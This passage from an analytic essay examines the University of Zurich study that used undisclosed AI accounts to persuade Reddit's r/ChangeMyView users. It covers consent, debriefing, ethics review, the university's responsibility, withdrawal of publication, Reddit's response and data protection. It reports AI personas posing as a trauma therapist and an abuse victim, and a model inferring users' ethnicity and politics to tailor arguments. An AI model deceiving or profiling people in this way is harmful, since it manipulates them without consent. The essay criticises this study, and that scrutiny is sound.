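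#### Expected knowledge

Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, called the project's scientific quality "more than dubious" and told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics". On this view, researchers can't justify acting without consent by pointing to the value of their results if the study's design is unlikely to produce any.

It is only fair to judge the decision by what the researchers could have known at the time. They couldn't have known that personalization would bring no measurable benefit, for instance, but they did know from the start that their main selling point, the comparison with human commenters, would be observational. A committee could also have asked why they needed to profile anyone, since they could have compared AI with human commenters using the Generic condition alone.

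The moderators' claim that the research "demonstrates nothing new" is too harsh, because little of the earlier evidence came from field studies. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding agrees with laboratory results. That agreement is of some use as a check on those results, but a finding that many experts would have predicted is a weaker reason to override consent than a surprising one.

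Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research, but distinguished social value from scientific value. The researchers mostly asserted that their experiment had social value. Trott thinks they had a duty to weigh specific benefits against specific harms, and that calling the topic important was not enough.

#### Debriefing and the chance to withdraw

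The researchers intended to tell the forum's users about the experiment. According to The Atlantic, they asked the moderators if they could debrief the forum once the experiment was over. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish, and the researchers refused both. The two sides argued for more than a month, so the researchers were not solely to blame for the delay in telling users.

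Even so, their proposal seems to have fallen short of Hurst's condition. The Atlantic describes an announcement to the forum and mentions no offer to let people remove their data. An announcement would also miss anyone who had stopped reading the forum. Sen and colleagues note that debriefing has practical limits in large or anonymous online studies, but these researchers had the username of every poster they had answered and could have sent perhaps a thousand messages.

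The timing of disclosure was a harder problem, because telling each person straight after the exchange would have exposed the experiment within days. Someone who argued with an AI account in November therefore had to wait until at least March to find out. A right to withdraw their data would have partly made up for the wait, especially for people whose ethnicity and politics a model had inferred.

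#### Permission from the community

Hurst says the rule about community permission originally concerned research in rural communities but applies equally to a school, where researchers would ask the administration first. Hurst would have treated CMV's moderators the same way, because they had taken on a duty to protect the forum. No one disputes that the researchers never asked the moderators for permission.

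The researchers' argument for secrecy is weakest when applied to the moderators. The researchers needed original posters to be unaware of the experiment, but the moderators could have known about it and kept quiet. Telling the moderators would have made the study unfeasible only because they would have said no.

Giving moderators a veto has a real drawback, since malicious users don't ask permission and the communities that refuse may be the ones most worth studying. However, another reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report, who moderates other sites, replied that an expected refusal is never an acceptable reason for not asking. The reader drew on the ethicist Sissela Bok's argument that a society can agree to keep war plans secret without knowing what the plans are. The reader suggested that researchers could likewise ask a forum's members whether they would accept some undisclosed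 posts for research, without saying when or where. The reader expected most members to refuse, but if the members had agreed, the researchers could have kept much of the uncertainty they wanted.

The same reader suggested a new forum with rules that allow AI accounts, but conceded that it would probably attract too few people. The researchers avoided that difficulty by taking advantage of CMV, a working community that volunteers had spent years building. Sen and colleagues compare the experiment to a 2021 case in which University of Minnesota researchers sent flawed code to the Linux kernel project to test how well its maintainers reviewed contributions, without telling them.

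Hurst would have required the moderators' authorization and a debriefing with a chance to opt out, and the experiment had neither. Hurst was less certain about the personas, admitting that a committee might not have foreseen the AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim.

### Facebook's precedent and the future of public experiments

Several scholars compared the case with Facebook's emotion study, published in 2014. According to *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, Facebook adjusted the news feeds of 689,003 users without their knowledge for a week in January 2012, to test whether seeing more positive or negative posts would change what they wrote. Defenders of that study could at least argue that Facebook's data policy allowed it, whereas the Zurich researchers broke the forum's rules. Fiesler told The Atlantic that the Zurich experiment "felt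 a lot more personal".

The Zurich researchers also had more guidance to draw on than Facebook did. *The Ethics of Consent* (Fiesler, Vitak and Zimmer, 2025) notes that researchers in human-computer interaction have already examined bots in field experiments, debriefing in large-scale studies and platform research without explicit consent.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends the right to study technology's effects on society, condemned the experiment but worried about what might follow. In its statement, *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias argue that the study was clearly unethical and that the researchers wronged the people the AI may have manipulated, the marginalized groups it impersonated, CMV, and other scientists, who depend on public trust.

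But Gilbert and colleagues also warn that companies use ethics scandals as an excuse to restrict independent research while continuing to experiment on their own users. They think companies are probably already running many more unethical experiments with generative AI, under less oversight than scientists face, though they give no examples. For this reason, they don't want the case to lead researchers to give up field experiments in general. They point out that Reddit communities have long worked with scientists, and they ask ethics boards and journals to be especially vigilant about AI research. They also want regulators to support transparency about experiments on the public, whether run by a scientist, a company or "some random person with a large language model".

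## Who was answerable and what became of the study

An ethics committee reviewed the Zurich experiment about seven months before the first AI comment appeared on CMV. The researchers and the university later described that review very differently.

### What the ethics committee decided

The researchers stated in their draft paper that the University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the study. They told the CMV Mod Team the same and gave an approval number, 24.04.01, which the team published.

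Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported the university's account. Rita Ziegler, who handles media relations for the university, said the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the study in April 2024. The study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debate, and according to Swissinfo the only one that involved AI bots. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Ziegler said this advice was not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for running the project and publishing the results.

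CMV banned undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers could not have run this experiment while following the advice about rules. Perhaps the committee expected them to negotiate an exception with the moderators first.

The committee could have done more than give advice. Its rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), allow it to give a positive opinion, a negative one, or a positive one that holds only if the researchers meet certain conditions. Ziegler's statement does not specify which the researchers received. If the opinion was positive with some recommendations attached, both accounts are true, since the researchers could call it approval and the university could point to advice they had ignored. A conditional opinion would be much worse for the researchers, because they would have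 lost their approval by breaking the conditions. The approval number suggests that the opinion was not negative, but only the opinion itself would show which kind it was.

The rules give the committee no means of checking on a study once it has started. The committee reviews what a project leader submits, gives its opinion within two months and files the documents.

### Whether personalization needed a new review

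The moderators also accused the researchers of changing the study after the review. They said the committee had authorized "values based arguments" and the researchers then switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again. Alpert and Adams repeat the charge and call the change "a clear violation of the ethical oversight process".

The violation is less clear under the committee's own rules. The researchers had told the moderators about a provision for group applications, and the 2020 rules do contain one. It lets a team submit several related studies before working out every detail. Applicants describe each study as fully as they can at the time, and they should apply again if a later change means they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a checklist question they had previously answered "no".

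Under this test, even a large change to the study matters only if it changes an answer. The Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences Ethics Committee's *Checklist to Self-Assess Studies Concerning Their Ethical Safety* (2022) includes a question about people who take part without knowing it and another about deliberate deception. An application for a covert experiment with AI accounts should have had "yes" answers to both from the start. The checklist also includes a question about asking participants to disclose sensitive information, but none about inferring it from their posts elsewhere. The researchers could therefore have added profiling without changing any "no" to a "yes".

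If that is what happened, the researchers may have technically followed the rules. That would be a weak defense, because a committee that had read about values-based arguments had no reason to expect a model to guess people's ethnicity. The moderators thought the group provision itself carried "a high risk of abuse", and they seem to be right about that.

### Whether the university was still responsible

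The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study. It said that none of its researchers or students had worked on the Reddit project while it was running, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers who ran it, not with the university.

In April 2025, the university had treated the matter as its responsibility. Nathalie Huber, another media officer, confirmed to Retraction Watch that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The university also told 404 Media that it could not disclose the researchers' identities or "the department where the research took place", which suggests the research was done at the university. The researchers referred journalists' inquiries to the university's press office.

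These statements are hard to reconcile. The reports mention both a "lead researcher" and a "principal investigator" but don't make clear whether they are the same person. They also don't explain what effect a warning would have on someone who had left the university months earlier.

The departure also raises the question of whether the approval still applied. Under the 2020 rules, a positive opinion lasts for up to 48 months, but the rules do not cover a project leader's departure during that time. In March 2025 the researchers were still citing the approval to the moderators, who understood them to be at the University of Zurich. If the university's dates are right, the team was relying on the name of an institution that its leader had left. In that case, though, nobody at the university was supervising a study that its own committee had singled out as difficult.

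### The decision not to publish

In their complaint, the moderators asked the university to advise against publication and do whatever it could to prevent it. They also wanted an internal review of how the study had been approved, a public apology, closer oversight of AI experiments on people, and a rule that researchers must get moderators' permission before interacting with a forum's users.

The moderators had complained about the ethics committee's review, and the committee's own chair replied that it had no legal authority to stop publication and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The chair also said a careful investigation had already taken place, but after the moderators went public, the university announced that the relevant authorities would "now investigate" the incidents in detail and review how it assesses studies.

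The researchers at first defended their work on Reddit and, according to Synopsis, a website at the University of Lausanne, continued to press for publication. On 29 April, the day after Reddit announced its legal demands, Ziegler told Retraction Watch that they had decided not to publish. The university insisted to 404 Media that this was the researchers' own decision. The university may well not have ordered it, but it is hard to believe that Reddit's threat played no part.

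The researchers gave up publishing a journal article, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also permanently stopped using the dataset. By 30 April, the public could no longer open the draft on Google Drive, but Retraction Watch had already downloaded a copy and changed its link to point to it.

#### Whether anyone should use the results

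The moderators opposed publication mainly to deter similar experiments. They argued that if researchers could break a community's rules and still publish, others would do the same, and forums would become more vulnerable to experiments without consent. They also doubted the study's quality, but said that even a properly designed study conducted this way would be unethical.

The committee, however, thought the knowledge was worth having, and withholding it could not undo what had happened to the people on the forum. An anonymous commenter on Retraction Watch's first report thought the results were worth the possible fallout "by a large margin".

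There is also an argument for publishing the paper even if its results are weak. The claim that AI far outperformed human commenters had already spread through the press, and journal reviewers could have pressed the researchers on the gaps in their analysis. The figures still circulate without the data needed to check them. Keeping the paper out of journals denied the researchers a reward, but it probably did more to prevent scrutiny of the claim than to limit its influence.

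Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments, which is a partial remedy. The moderators could consistently oppose the paper and release the comments, because outsiders such as Jaidka and Ahmed can study the archive without giving the original team any credit. But the archive doesn't label the experimental conditions, so nobody can use it to repeat the comparison between personalized and generic replies.

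The researchers could also have written to the original posters, asked for their consent, and published only the data of those who agreed. The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät*, the committee's guidance for applicants, requires researchers who have collected data covertly to get participants' written consent before using it. They must also explain any deception immediately after data collection ends. This version dates from September 2025, so it doesn't show what the researchers had to do at the time. Asking for consent would have left a smaller and probably biased sample, as people who felt used would be the most likely to refuse, but it would have given participants a say that neither the committee nor the moderators offered them.

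### Reddit's response

Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Lee said it violated academic and human rights norms and broke Reddit's user agreement, its site-wide rules and r/ChangeMyView's own rules. According to 404 Media, the company was considering legal action against the university and the researchers, and Lee wanted the researchers "held accountable for their misdeeds".

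Reddit's exact demands are unclear. A Swissinfo article in circulation by June 2025 described them as unspecified and reported no settlement or lawsuit. By then the researchers had given up both the paper and the dataset, so Reddit may have had little to gain from suing.

Reddit banned the accounts. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that Reddit also worked with the moderators to remove the AI-written content. As a result, anyone who hadn't yet gone back to the threads could no longer see what an AI account had told them, at least until the archive came out.

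Lee also promised to strengthen Reddit's detection of inauthentic content, and the company says it has since refined its automated detection. A spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had identified most of the researchers' accounts, which fits the 21 of 34 that it shadow-banned. But the other 13 came to light only because the researchers disclosed them.

Reddit has a commercial interest in the matter as well as a duty to its users. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI has an agreement to train its models on Reddit content. That content would presumably be worth less to a buyer looking for human conversation if it were full of undisclosed AI text.

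### The data protection question

The profiling of original posters also drew the attention of Dominika Blonski, the data protection commissioner for the canton of Zurich. Blonski told Swissinfo that media reports pointed to possible violations of data protection law. She had not opened a formal investigation and first needed to establish whether the university had conducted the research or individuals had done so on their own initiative.

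The university's claim about the lead researcher's departure also matters here because a cantonal commissioner supervises public bodies, such as the university, while Swiss federal data protection law governs private individuals. If the researchers were acting privately, Blonski might not have jurisdiction over the case.

The researchers had maintained that they used only broad attributes. But the university's 2025 guidance treats a combination of fairly specific traits as personal data if it fits only a few people, even without a name. An age bracket, an ethnicity and a political leaning would together describe many people in London but perhaps very few in a small town, and the profiling model could record a person's city. The guidance also lets participants demand deletion of their data until researchers have irreversibly anonymized it. The researchers promised to stop using the dataset,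 but that promise does not commit them to deleting it.

It is uncertain whether Blonski took the matter further. No heading in the contents list of the commissioner's 2025 annual report, on datenschutz.ch, mentions Reddit or the experiment. This is weak evidence that the matter did not become a major case, since it could appear under a more general heading.

### The promised stricter review

The university was still investigating the affair internally when Swissinfo reported on it, and had announced no findings. It had promised that the ethics committee would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments on their platforms.

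The University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) contains a question, absent from the 2022 version, about whether a study might conflict with the norms of a group or platform its participants belong to. The notes to the question mention online platforms with their own rules, say that researchers will often need to work with community representatives, and warn that a study can harm a group even if it respects each participant's rights. The Reddit experiment is the obvious explanation for the new question, but the checklist doesn't refer to it, and the committee could have added the question at any time after 2022.

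The new question is much weaker than the rule the moderators had asked for. According to the notes, researchers don't always have to follow a community's rules, but they must carefully weigh and justify any departure. The Zurich researchers could have tried to meet that standard by arguing, as they had to the moderators, that the topic was too important to leave unstudied.

The newer checklist looks weaker in one respect. The 2022 English version required an application to the committee if the answer to any of the main questions was "yes", while the 2026 German version only recommends one, though some of this difference may come from translation. The 2025 guidance is firmer about group applications. A change that turns a "no" into a "yes" now requires a new application, but researchers still decide whether that has happened.

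The new question probably would not have prevented the experiment. When the researchers applied to the committee in 2024, it recognized the problem and told them to obey the platform's rules. It had no way of knowing that they hadn't, and the revised checklist relies just as heavily on researchers to report on themselves.
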